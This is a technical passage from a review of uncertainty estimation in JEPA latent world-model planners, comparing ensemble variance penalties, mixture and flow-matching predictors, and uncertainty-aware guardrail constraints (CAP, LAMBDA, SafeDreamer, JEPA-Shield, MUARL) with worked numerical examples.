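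### One situation with two outcomes

Suppose the next latent state is a single number that is equally likely to be −1 or +1. A predictor that learns from squared error settles on the output $c$ with the lowest expected loss,

$$\tfrac12(c-1)^2 + \tfrac12(c+1)^2 = c^2 + 1,$$

which is $c = 0$, an outcome that never happens. If the goal is also at 0, the plan has an energy of 0, although the real outcome always lies at a distance of 1 from the goal.

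Every member of an ensemble trained on the same examples also outputs 0, so ensemble disagreement is zero. A predictor that samples possible futures returns −1 or +1 with equal probability, giving a variance of 1. That variance correctly describes the randomness, but it doesn't measure ignorance, because more data would not reduce it.

Ignorance here would be uncertainty about the odds. A model has little reason to believe the outcomes are equally likely after seeing each once, but very good reason after seeing each a million times. The table compares the two cases. Its last row applies Bayes' rule with a prior that treats all odds as equally plausible.

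| Quantity | One example of each outcome | A million of each |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error prediction | 0 | 0 |
| Variance among members that share the data | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of sampled futures | 1 | 1 |
| Variance among members that each learn from a resampled dataset | 0.5 | 0.0000005 |
| Standard deviation of the estimated probability of +1 | 0.22 | 0.0004 |

Only the values in the last two rows change with the amount of data. Resampling works in this example because some resampled datasets contain only one of the two outcomes, but it can't add examples that the original dataset lacks.

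### Adding ensemble variance to the planning cost

PLDM, the JEPA planner that builds on VICReg, is the usual example of a planner with an uncertainty term. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, define its basic planning cost as the distance to the goal embedding added up over every predicted step, so a plan scores better if it approaches the goal early. The agent plans with MPPI and normally replans after each action. Arnez and Gomez-Villa describe a PLDM cost with a second term, the variance among an ensemble of predictors:

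$$C = C_{\text{goal}} + \beta \sum_t \sum_j \operatorname{Var}_m\big(\hat z^{(m)}_{t,j}\big),$$

where $m$ indexes the ensemble members, $j$ the latent coordinates and $t$ the steps. They give no value for the weight $\beta$.

If the goal cost is a squared distance, one weight has a clear meaning. Let $\bar z$ be the average of the members' predictions. The average of their energies is then

$$\mathbb{E}_m\lVert \hat z^{(m)} - z_g\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar z - z_g\rVert^2 + \sum_j \operatorname{Var}_m\big(\hat z^{(m)}_j\big).$$

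Scoring a plan by its average energy over the ensemble is therefore the same as scoring the average prediction and adding a variance penalty with $\beta = 1$. A higher weight penalises uncertainty beyond its effect on the expected cost. The weight does not need to change with the latent scale, because both terms grow by the same factor. PLDM's distance is not squared, so halving every latent coordinate halves the distance but divides the variance by four. A weight chosen for one trained model would then penalise uncertainty half as strongly, relative to distance, in a model whose latents are half as large.

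The same identity can make a planner reckless when the cost tells it to stay away from something. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of PLDM's goal cost, without retraining the model, so that the agent would avoid a given state. If a designer did this with a squared distance to a bad state $z_b$, the average over the ensemble would be

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[-\lVert \hat z^{(m)} - z_b\rVert^2\big] = -\lVert \bar z - z_b\rVert^2 - \sum_j \operatorname{Var}_m\big(\hat z^{(m)}_j\big),$$

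which rewards disagreement. Suppose a person stands at position 0. Every member predicts that plan A will leave the robot at position 1, so its cost is −1. For plan B, half the members predict position 0 and half predict position 2, so its cost is −2. The planner prefers plan B, although half of the ensemble predicts a collision. With an unsquared distance the two plans would tie, which is hardly better.

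A penalty can also block the only way to the goal. In one test, Sobal and colleagues used two rooms joined by a single door and always placed the goal in the room the agent did not start in. They trained each method on 3 million transitions, either from good-quality data or from data in which no trajectory passed through the door. PLDM succeeded in 79.6% of trials with the good data and 34.4% without door crossings, averaged over three seeds. The success rates of four methods that learn a goal-reaching policy fell from 86–96% to 8–26%.

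Every successful plan in this test has to go through the door, but the second dataset contains no crossings. If ensemble members disagreed there, a large enough penalty on that disagreement would keep the agent in its own room. This counts as failure in a test of reaching goals, though it might be the right behaviour in a test of safety, so the success rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a penalty was well chosen.

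Another method, HILP, reached the goal in every trial with both datasets. It learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, which suggests that a method can succeed despite the missing crossings if its distances reflect progress. But HILP also uses a policy instead of a planner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance. In mazes with new layouts, however, PLDM performed well and HILP poorly.

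### Penalty or information bonus

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions that minimise its expected free energy, a quantity that combines reaching preferred outcomes with gaining information. For a JEPA planner, Arnez and Gomez-Villa write the expected free energy of a plan $\pi$, up to a constant, as

$$G_\pi = \underbrace{\frac{1}{2\sigma_g^2}\sum_\tau \lVert z_\tau - z_g\rVert^2}_{\text{goal cost}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_\tau \big(h(Z_\tau \mid \pi) - C_\epsilon\big)}_{\text{coverage of future states}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_\tau\sum_j \operatorname{Var}_m\big(\hat z^{(m)}_{\tau,j}\big)}_{\text{information about the model}}.$$

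Here $h(Z_\tau \mid \pi)$ is the entropy of the latent states the plan might lead to, $C_\epsilon$ is the entropy of the observation noise, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of the dynamics. They claim that this expression without the coverage term equals the planning cost $C_{\text{goal}} + \beta C_{\text{unc}}$, where $C_{\text{unc}}$ is the ensemble variance.

The signs agree only if $\beta$ is negative. The agent minimises $G_\pi$, and the variance has a minus sign, so disagreement makes a plan more attractive. Multiplying the expression by $2\sigma_g^2$ gives the implied weight,

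$$\beta = -\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Elsewhere in the paper, Arnez and Gomez-Villa call the ensemble term a penalty, which requires a positive $\beta$. The derivation supports using ensemble variance only to guide exploration, as in Plan2Explore, and not to avoid unfamiliar plans.

The size of the bonus is also doubtful, because the variance term is a first-order approximation to the information gain, which for one coordinate with ensemble variance $v$ is $\tfrac12\ln(1 + v/\sigma^2)$. When $v/\sigma^2$ is 0.1, the approximation gives 0.050 and the logarithm gives 0.048. When the ratio is 10, they give 5.0 and 1.2. The approximation overstates the value of exploring, and the error is largest where the ensemble members disagree most.

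The coverage term favours plans with a wide range of possible outcomes. Arnez and Gomez-Villa argue that no current JEPA world model computes it. SIGReg raises the entropy of the embeddings over the whole training set, but doesn't measure how widely a particular plan's outcomes would spread. A deterministic predictor can't supply the term, because it returns one future for each action sequence. Assuming the same fixed noise around every prediction gives all plans the same entropy, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Estimating the term requires a model that predicts several futures for each action sequence.

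### Predicting a distribution over futures

*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) replaces the single predicted latent state with a probability distribution. The V stands for "variational", and the method is separate from the video model V-JEPA 2. Training makes the encoded future probable under the predicted distribution, and a second loss term regularises the latent states. A planner can sample several futures for each plan and compare their costs.

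In the simplest version, the distribution is a single Gaussian. For the future that is either −1 or +1, the best Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Its spread is right, but it puts 38% of its probability within 0.5 of zero, where no outcome ever falls. More data would not shrink the variance, so in this example it is purely aleatoric. When the model is biased, a learned variance may also include some of that error, just as the ensembles Jiménez and colleagues studied counted shared bias as noise.

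Huang tested VJEPA on a small linear system with a "noisy TV", a source of strong but irrelevant variation. The variation caused representation collapse in models that reconstruct their observations, but VJEPA filtered it out. This filtering helps a planner if the variation really is irrelevant. The experiment doesn't test whether the predicted spread grows in unfamiliar situations.

An extension called BJEPA multiplies two distributions, one from the learned dynamics and one that expresses a goal or physical constraint. The product can be misleadingly narrow. If both are Gaussian, with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2$, their product has

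$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\mu_1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\mu_2}{\sigma_2^2}\right).$$

Suppose the dynamics predict 0 with variance 1, while the constraint is centered at 10 with variance 1. The product of the two distributions has mean 5 and variance 0.5. It is narrower than either distribution even though the two disagree, and a value near 5 is extremely unlikely under the dynamics. A planner should therefore measure spread from the dynamics alone.

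The next version keeps distinct futures apart. Huang (2026), in *MDN-VJEPA*, predicts a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, using a mixture density network. Component $k$ has a probability $\pi_k$, a mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$. For the two-outcome future, one component can sit at −1 and another at +1. The total covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(z) = \sum_k \pi_k \Sigma_k + \sum_k \pi_k(\mu_k - \bar\mu)(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top, \qquad \bar\mu = \sum_k \pi_k\mu_k.$$

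This is the law of total variance again, but the sum is now over possible futures instead of ensemble members, which changes the meaning of the second term. If two ensemble members predict −1 and +1, they disagree about what will happen, whereas a single model with mixture components at −1 and +1 may have learned from a million examples that both happen. Huang says explicitly that the formula does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

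Each future in a rollout must also stay consistent from step to step. In a test with simulated video, an object could turn upward, go straight or turn downward. When the model picked a component independently at each step, all three directions appeared at every step, but 99.6% of the sampled trajectories switched between them at least once. Choosing one component for the whole trajectory removed the switching.

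### Planning with the whole distribution

Huang's navigation experiment shows how much averaging can hurt a planner's performance. A simulated robot has to get past an obstacle, and the same action may take it above or below. The model predicts 12 steps ahead, and the results are averages over five seeds. The first three rows of the table use the same trained mixture model and differ only in how the planner scores its predictions.

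| Prediction and scoring rule | Collisions | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, cost of the average trajectory | 55.6% | 1.20 |
| Mixture, average cost over sampled trajectories | 0.25% | 1.16 |
| Mixture, average cost over the worst outcomes | 0.16% | 1.17 |
| Single Gaussian, average cost | 0.00% | 1.45 |
| Several trajectories with no spread around each | 6.0% | 1.16 |
| True simulator probabilities, average cost | 0.18% | 1.16 |

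The average of a path above the obstacle and a path below it can look acceptable even if one of the two hits the obstacle. The first two rows use the same world model, so the difference between them comes entirely from the scoring rule. A planner that has a distribution over futures should therefore compute the cost of each future and then average the costs, rather than average the futures first.

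The single Gaussian avoided every collision, although its predicted failure probabilities were wrong by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.05 for the mixture model. It spread probability over the space between the two branches, so the planner took a detour about 25% longer than the mixture's route. An inaccurate risk estimate can be safe when it overestimates the risk and there is room for a detour. In a narrow corridor, a planner using the same model might reject every route.

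Huang also trained the model so that predicting many steps at once would agree with repeated one-step prediction, which matters for imagined rollouts. The gap between the two predictions fell by 22%, but the closer agreement did not make the branch probabilities more accurate. Their average error rose from 0.016 to 0.054.

The predictors in the navigation experiment work directly on the robot's simulated state, without a learned encoder. The test situations come from the same simulator settings as the training data. The results are strong evidence for planning with several futures when the model's probabilities for them are accurate, but they don't show what the mixture would predict for an unfamiliar kind of obstacle.

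### Uncertainty as a reason to look

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of its predictions to search for goals that the robot can't yet see, such as a fridge outside its field of view. A deterministic model trained in kitchens with the fridge on the right will predict a fridge on the right even in a kitchen where it is on the left. EpicWorldModel instead predicts several possible kitchens.

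It learns to do so by flow matching, which transforms random noise into plausible futures. Training takes a noise vector $z^{(0)}$ and the real future latent state $z^{(1)}$, picks a point on the straight line between them, and teaches the network the velocity that leads from noise to future:

$$z^{(s)} = (1-s)\,z^{(0)} + s\,z^{(1)}, \qquad \text{velocity} = z^{(1)} - z^{(0)}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

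During planning, the model samples a noise vector and follows the learned velocities from it to a predicted future. A variant that learns the average velocity over the whole path needs only one network evaluation per sample. In the two-outcome example, negative noise values would move to −1 and positive ones to +1. The encoder learns alongside the predictor, and SIGReg prevents collapse.

For each plan, the model draws $N$ futures and computes their variance, averaged over the $d$ latent coordinates:

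$$\mathcal U = \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\hat z_j[i]\big), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

The cross-entropy planner then uses $\mathcal U$ as a bonus, so it balances progress towards the goal against visiting places whose contents it can't predict. Feng and colleagues report success rates up to 22% higher than LeWorldModel's on tasks with hidden information, and results that match or beat those of every other method they compared.

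They call the $N$ samples an ensemble, but all of them come from one trained network. Their spread reflects the range of futures the network predicts, and it need not grow when training data is scarce. In the definitions used for ensembles of predictors, the fridge's position is a hidden variable, so uncertainty about it is aleatoric. The robot can remove this uncertainty by turning around to look, but not by training on more recordings of other kitchens.

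A bonus of this kind is sensible when looking removes the uncertainty. Once the robot has seen the fridge, the sampled futures agree and the bonus for looking in that direction disappears. The bonus for looking at a screen of random pictures would persist indefinitely if the encoder retained the pictures, because the next picture is always unpredictable. VJEPA can filter out such variation, which could help, but an encoder may also filter out something that matters.

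Feng and colleagues justify the bonus by showing that the entropy of the predicted future is at most $\tfrac d2\ln(2\pi e\,\mathcal U)$. The missing coverage term measures that entropy, so EpicWorldModel comes close to supplying it. But Arnez and Gomez-Villa's objection to VICReg also applies here, because raising an upper bound on entropy need not raise the entropy. For example, an observation whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 provides 0.69 nats of information about a future that is either −1 or +1, but 4.6 nats about a Gaussian future with the same variance of 1. The bonus is the same for both futures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and treat $\mathcal U$ as a practical bonus instead of an entropy estimate.

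They also describe $\mathcal U$ as an absolute scale from 0, a confident prediction, to 1, a prediction as spread out as the embeddings of the whole dataset. That is true on average, but individual situations can exceed 1. For example, if one situation in ten accounted for all of the most extreme tenth of a coordinate's values, the variance within that situation would be about 4.4. An engineer would still have to calibrate any cutoff on real errors.

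### Which failures an uncertainty term can repair

Adding an ensemble-variance penalty addresses only some of the reasons a planner can choose a bad low-energy plan. In Huang's experiment, the model predicted both outcomes well, but averaging them caused the error, and the fix was to use the full distribution. The penalty also can't help when the goal lies beyond the end of the rollout or when, as on SLIM, the predictions barely depend on the actions. It can help when the ranking is wrong because the model lacks data about some plans, provided the ensemble members disagree about those plans in particular.

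Before adding other terms to the energy, engineers could check how well it ranks plans by executing a sample of plans in a simulator and computing the rank correlation between their energies and actual outcomes. Arnez and Gomez-Villa predict that this correlation will be higher with SIGReg than with VICReg, but they have not tested it. If the correlation is low even in familiar situations, the latent distance or the search needs to be improved first. If it is low only in unfamiliar situations, adding an uncertainty term could help.

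Arnez and Gomez-Villa also prove that if a planner re-encodes a real observation after every action, errors no longer accumulate along the executed trajectory. This guarantee has limited value for choosing actions because the planner still picks each action by comparing long imagined rollouts, and an error at the tenth imagined step can make it pick the wrong first action.

To separate chance from ignorance, a JEPA planner would need an ensemble of models that each predict a distribution. Suppose three members estimate the probability of +1 in the two-outcome example. Their estimates are all 0.5 in a familiar situation but 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in an unfamiliar one, where their mean predictions are therefore −0.8, 0 and 0.8.

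| Situation | Average variance within members | Variance of members' means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

A single predictor trained to match the combined distribution would show a variance of 1 in both cases. If the variance within members is kept separate from the variance between them, a designer could weight the two differently, for instance by averaging costs over the futures within each member and adding a penalty for the variance between members. A robot could then look around a corner for a hidden fridge while still avoiding a floor for which the members predict different effects on its wheels.

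## Ways to make a guardrail cost respond to uncertainty

A penalty on ensemble variance applies to every uncertain plan, whether the uncertainty is about where a box will end up or whether a person will get hurt. A guardrail cost covers only outcomes that the designer wants to rule out. If it also depends on uncertainty, it can make a planner cautious about those outcomes specifically.

### Fixed rules and learned inputs

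For JEPA planners, the idea goes back to the autonomous-agent architecture LeCun (2022) proposed in a position paper. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the architecture's cost module, which outputs a single number for the agent's predicted discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and can't be trained, and it measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The other part, the critic, learns to predict later values of the intrinsic cost. LeCun has since used "guardrails" for fixed safety objectives that a planner must satisfy whatever its task.

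In Meta AI's account, the world model handles uncertainty and must be able to represent several possible predictions, as when a driver slows down at an intersection in case another car doesn't stop. In slides for an April 2022 talk, LeCun (2022) writes every cost, fixed or trained, as a function of a state $s$. Such a function returns the same number for a state whether the prediction of that state is reliable or a guess. To slow down like the driver, a planner has to score several predicted states, and its caution depends on how it combines the scores.

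A fixed rule can also receive a wrong input. In LeCun's (2023) talk slides on "objective-driven AI", the perception module computes an abstract representation of the world's state. Suppose a guardrail adds a cost whenever a robot's gripper comes within 10 centimetres of a person. The rule is fixed, but it gets the distance from a learned latent state. If the encoder fails to represent the person, the rule works as written but adds no cost, even when the gripper is too close.

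Further training can change what the rule means. For example, if the first latent coordinate represents height, a rule might cap height by forbidding values above 2. Equally good encoders can differ by a rotation or reflection, so a retrained encoder might represent height in a different coordinate or reverse its sign. The same code would then no longer cap height.

### Where a plan leads and whether that is unsafe

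A guardrail can be uncertain because the planner doesn't know which state will follow, or because it doesn't know whether that state is dangerous. Suppose several latent predictors give states $\hat z_m$, and several cost models $c_n$ estimate how unsafe a state is. Pick one of each at random. The law of total variance then gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(c) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_m\big(\mathbb{E}_n[c_n(\hat z_m)]\big)}_{\text{where the plan leads}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[\operatorname{Var}_n(c_n(\hat z_m))\big]}_{\text{whether that is unsafe}}.$$

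The same variance in cost can come from disagreement between predictors or between cost models. For example, a planner might have two of each. In the first case, the predictors give different positions for a cup, and both cost models rate one position 0 and the other 1. In the second case, both predictors give the same position near the table's edge, but one cost model rates it 0 and the other rates it 1. The average cost is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25 in both cases. More data about how cups move would help in the first case, but the second would need more labelled examples of unsafe positions. A planner with several predictors but only one cost model would detect no uncertainty in the second case.

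In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) handle only the first kind. Their planner parks simulated vehicles using LeWorldModel with frozen weights. One added network converts imagined latent states into the vehicle's motion, and a second marks unsafe areas in the current camera image. They measured the motion errors on 1,000 held-out trajectories and use them to set a margin around every predicted path. For a truck with a trailer, the margin includes the angle between the two, so a plan that looks almost straight can still fail because the trailer might swing into an obstacle. The margin does not cover errors in the map of unsafe areas. If the second network misses a parked car, the truck can stay within its margin and still hit the car.

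*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also presents a method for planning under constraints in latent space. According to Kim and colleagues, the method accounts for errors in both the constraint predictions and the latent dynamics.

### Six rules applied to three plans

Suppose $M$ ensemble members predict guardrail costs $c_1, \dots, c_M$ for a plan, with mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (dividing by $M$). The table applies six rules to three plans, with $M = 5$. All five members give plan A a cost of 0.2. Four give plan B a cost of 0, and the fifth gives it 0.8. Plan C contains a hazard that the encoder dropped, so every member gives it 0.

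| Rule | Quantity the planner limits | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\bar c$ | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | $\bar c + \kappa\sigma$, with $\kappa = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Worst member | $\max_m c_m$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average of the worst 40% of costs | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Probability of violation | Share of members with $c_m > 0.5$ | 0% | 20% | 0% |
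| Ceiling on uncertainty | $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

Plan B beats plan A only on expected cost, because averaging dilutes the one bad prediction. Plan A ranks higher once $\kappa$ exceeds $0.04/0.32 = 0.125$, so a small weight on uncertainty is enough to reverse the ranking here. If the limits are 0.3 for the first four rules, 10% for the probability and 0.1 for $\sigma$, plan B passes only the first of the six rules. Plans A and C pass all six.

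The second rule is common. For example, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines a "fear" signal as a weighted combination of predicted safety cost and ensemble uncertainty. In a five-member ensemble, the highest cost is never more than two standard deviations above the mean, so $\kappa = 2$ is at least as strict as using the highest cost.

The worst-member rule gets stricter as the ensemble grows. If the costs are normally distributed, the highest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of fifty is 2.2 above. A limit chosen for five members would therefore be too strict for fifty. CVaR avoids this by averaging a fixed share of the highest costs. Averaging the worst 100% gives the mean, and averaging the worst 20% of five costs gives the worst member's cost.

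Limiting the probability of violation ignores how serious a violation is. The ranking of plans also depends on the cutoff. If a violation meant any cost above 0.1, all five members would predict one for plan A and only one would for plan B, reversing their order. Small ensembles also can't support a strict limit. Even if the members were independent samples from all plausible models, five predictions without a violation would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a violation probability as high as 45%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 such predictions. Real ensemble members share data and errors, so their agreement is even weaker evidence.

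A ceiling on uncertainty can't replace a limit on cost, because if five members all predict a cost of 0.8, the standard deviation of their predictions is zero. The ceiling is more useful when it limits disagreement between latent states instead of costs. If the members predict widely different states, but a cost model trained on few hazards assigns every state a cost of 0, then every quantity in the table is zero and only a limit on latent disagreement would reject the plan.

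Neither these rules nor any other function of the five costs can detect the hazard in plan C, because every member predicts a cost of 0, just as for a harmless plan. The latent predictions also agree. Detecting the hazard requires information from outside the latent state, such as a comparison of the camera image with its reconstruction.

A planner can also base the worst case on errors it has already observed. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) records recent differences between predicted and encoded latent states, uses them to build a set of plausible states around the next prediction, and evaluates safety at the worst state in that set. The agent is therefore only slightly cautious while its predictions are accurate and more cautious when they fail. The method can catch an error that all ensemble members share, but only after the error has affected a prediction. On the oily floor,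 the errors would start to grow only once the robot was sliding.

### Penalties and constraints

The planner still has to weigh the guardrail against the task. With a fixed penalty, it minimises the task cost plus $\lambda$ times the guardrail cost. Suppose plan A has a task cost of 5 and plan B a task cost of 1, and the guardrail uses the mean plus one standard deviation. With $\lambda = 10$, the totals are

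$$\text{A: } 5 + 10 \times 0.20 = 7.0, \qquad \text{B: } 1 + 10 \times 0.48 = 5.8.$$

The planner chooses plan B. It would choose plan A only if $\lambda$ were above $4/0.28 \approx 14.3$. If a bonus for finishing early lowered plan B's task cost to −10, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 54. A large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. A constraint that caps the guardrail cost at 0.3 excludes plan B whatever its reward.

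As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, show how the two are related. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected safety cost and $d$ the limit on that cost. Then

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\big[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big] = \begin{cases} J(\pi) & \text{if } J_c(\pi) \le d,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

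If the policy meets the limit, the bracket after $\lambda$ is zero or negative, so the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ and there is no penalty. If the policy breaks the limit, a larger $\lambda$ always lowers the score. A constraint thus works like a penalty whose weight can grow without bound.

In practice, an algorithm raises the weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, in steps:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \mu\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

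Plan B exceeds the limit by 0.18. With a step size $\mu = 10$ and a starting value of zero, $\lambda$ rises by 1.8 at each update, so the planner still prefers plan B until the eighth update, when $\lambda$ passes 14.3. An adaptive multiplier therefore enforces a constraint only after the multiplier has had time to grow.

With a constraint, a low task cost can't make up for a high guardrail cost, but prediction errors can still let unsafe plans through. Suppose 1,000 candidate plans have a true guardrail cost of 0.5, the limit is 0.3, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 23 of these plans will have estimates below the limit. If unsafe shortcuts also have the lowest task costs, the planner will choose one of the 23. Adding a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to the predicted guardrail cost reduces this form of model exploitation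 only if the ensemble's members disagree about those plans.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a large penalty did not prevent safety violations. One planner used LeWorldModel with an added network that predicted the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it penalised plans with a negative predicted distance. It broke a safety limit in 36.5% of car-parking trials, 41.7% of trials with a trailer and 12.5% of trials in a photorealistic car park. The full JEPA-Shield planner, which checks constraints over the whole margin, broke no limits in 288 trials, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. The two planners also predict safety in different ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the penalty with a constraint.

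### When no plan satisfies the constraint

A planner needs a rule for when every candidate plan exceeds the cost limit. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses a constrained version of the cross-entropy method. If enough sampled plans have a predicted cost below the limit, the planner keeps the ones with the highest reward. If too few do, it ranks all plans by predicted cost and ignores reward until the search finds safer ones.

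This is a sensible way to search, but it can lead to an unsafe action. If the two best plans have costs of 0.5 and 0.6 and the limit is 0.3, the robot carries out the first one. The plan with the lowest predicted cost may also be one like C, which looks safe only because the model can't represent its hazard.

Kim and colleagues' planner instead accepts each block of actions only if the vehicle could then brake to a halt without breaking a constraint anywhere in the margin. At the first block that fails this check, it keeps the last stopping manoeuvre that passed. If even the initial stopping manoeuvre fails, it reports failure instead of returning a plan. The planner checks the final plan again because that plan is a weighted average of sampled plans, and an average of safe plans can be unsafe.

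Stopping suits a parking vehicle, but a robot that has just lifted a heavy object may do more harm by freezing or letting go. Designers therefore need to choose a fallback action for each task, and the planner has to check that action before it becomes the robot's only option.

### From LAMBDA to MUARL

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added uncertainty to a safety constraint before LAMBDA. Their method, CAP, limits the predicted cost plus a multiple of model uncertainty $u$:

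$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le C.$$

Ma and colleagues adapt the argument behind MOPO. If the added term is at least as large as the effect of the model's errors on the total cost, every policy that satisfies the resulting constraint is also safe in the real environment. For tasks with camera images, they set $u$ to the disagreement among latent predictors, as in Plan2Explore.

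CAP changes $\kappa$ during training by adding a multiple of the difference between the real cost of the last episode and the limit. An agent whose cost is well below the limit therefore becomes less cautious. When the limit is zero, $\kappa$ can never fall, because a cost can't be negative.

As and colleagues' agent, LAMBDA, uses the worst-member rule in a recurrent state-space model. Instead of training several world models, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that one model passes through during training, and draws several models from that distribution. For each starting state, it simulates the policy in every sampled model and keeps the highest estimated reward and the highest estimated cost:

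$$\max_\pi \max_{\theta} J(\pi, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta} J_c(\pi, \theta) \le d,$$

where $\theta$ denotes a sampled model. The high reward estimate encourages the agent to try promising actions and the high cost estimate keeps it cautious. The two estimates may come from different models. Each $J_c$ is an average over the randomness within one model, so LAMBDA averages over chance and assumes the worst only about what the model doesn't know.

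LAMBDA was the only agent to meet the safety limit in all six simulated robot tasks that As and colleagues used, which provided camera images from the robot's point of view. It had 1 to 2 million steps of experience, while the methods without a world model had 10 million, or 100 million on the hardest task. LAMBDA failed to learn one task, pushing a box to a goal, which As and colleagues attribute to the robot's restricted view. They also report that LAMBDA found safer policies with higher rewards than a version that averaged over five sampled models. This supports using the worst case rather than the average, although the two versions also differed in how they estimated reward.

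SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3 and trains its world model to predict costs as well as rewards. One version uses the constrained search and scales each plan's predicted cost up to a full episode, so one predicted collision in a 15-step plan counts as about 67 in a 1,000-step episode (ignoring discounting). Another version trains an actor with an adaptive multiplier and doesn't search when it acts. On five tasks with camera images, the trained actor earned rewards similar to LAMBDA's with 94.3% lower costs.

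Neither SafeDreamer's search rule nor its actor's loss contains a term for model uncertainty, but its success doesn't necessarily mean that such a term is unnecessary. LAMBDA uses a much older version of Dreamer, so SafeDreamer's improvement over it may come from the better world model. SafeDreamer also kept collecting data from the same environments in which Huang and colleagues tested it, so real experience could correct its mistakes. They found that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state greatly affected its ability to reduce costs. That fits the problem with plan C, because a cost model can respond only to hazards that the latent state retains. *Towards Safe World Models* treats SafeDreamer as evidence that latent rollouts can support safety-aware learning under the benchmark's assumptions.

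MUARL, from *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), puts separate limits on cost and uncertainty. It adds an evidential network to the latent planner TD-MPC2 to estimate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in one run of the dynamics model. The planner uses MPPI, which in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) averages only the best sampled plans. MUARL penalizes predicted safety violations and model uncertainty, each with its own adaptive multiplier. With separate multipliers, the planner can reject an unfamiliar plan that a limit on cost alone would accept because its predicted cost is low.

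In a navigation task with a simulated car, MUARL's uncertainty estimate was much better at detecting OOD situations than an ensemble and a density model. In the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, versions of MUARL met the safety constraints more often than the other methods and had lower total costs, with competitive task performance. But training doesn't fix the scale of an evidential estimate, so a numerical limit on it has no fixed meaning. If the estimate falls as an imagined rollout drifts towards familiar states, the uncertainty constraint will also fail to catch the error.

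### Do these terms make agents too timid?

A common objection is that an agent that avoids everything uncertain will accomplish very little, and tests of CAP provide some evidence for this. Ma and colleagues tried fixed values of $\kappa$ on a running robot and on a car-racing game with camera images. With a value of 10, the agents often failed to learn to earn any reward, while values of 0 and 0.1 often led to policies that broke the limit.

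The penalty for which they prove safety is stricter still. Suppose the world has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and the agent has tried one of those actions $n$ times in a particular state. At a confidence level of $1-\delta$, the penalty for trying it again is proportional to

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{S}{8n}\,\ln\frac{4SA}{\delta}}.$$

$u$ bounds the total variation distance between the real and predicted next states, which never exceeds 1. With 64 states, 4 actions and 95% confidence, $u$ is still 0.89 after 100 visits and takes about 7,900 visits to fall to 0.1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting constraint may leave no acceptable policy.

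Agents with no uncertainty term can also become too cautious. In the racing game, any skid broke the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, which has a safety constraint but no world model, ended with no skids and a return of −3.2, worse than the 3.9 from random actions. CAP reached a return of 21.7 with an average cost of 0.4, but it broke the limit in about 93 of its 200 training episodes.

LAMBDA's results count against the objection. As and colleagues found that removing the safety constraint did not improve reward on three of the tasks, so caution did not measurably reduce reward there. Those tasks had safe routes to the goal, but not all tasks do.

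Kim and colleagues varied the parts of their planner separately. The table gives the percentage of the 96 trials in each setting that succeeded. A trial with a safety violation can't count as a success.

| Planner | Car | Truck with trailer | Photorealistic car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on predicted distance to obstacles | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 |
| Motion prediction without the constraint check | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 |
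| Constraint check without an uncertainty margin | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 |
| Constraint check with an uncertainty margin | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 |

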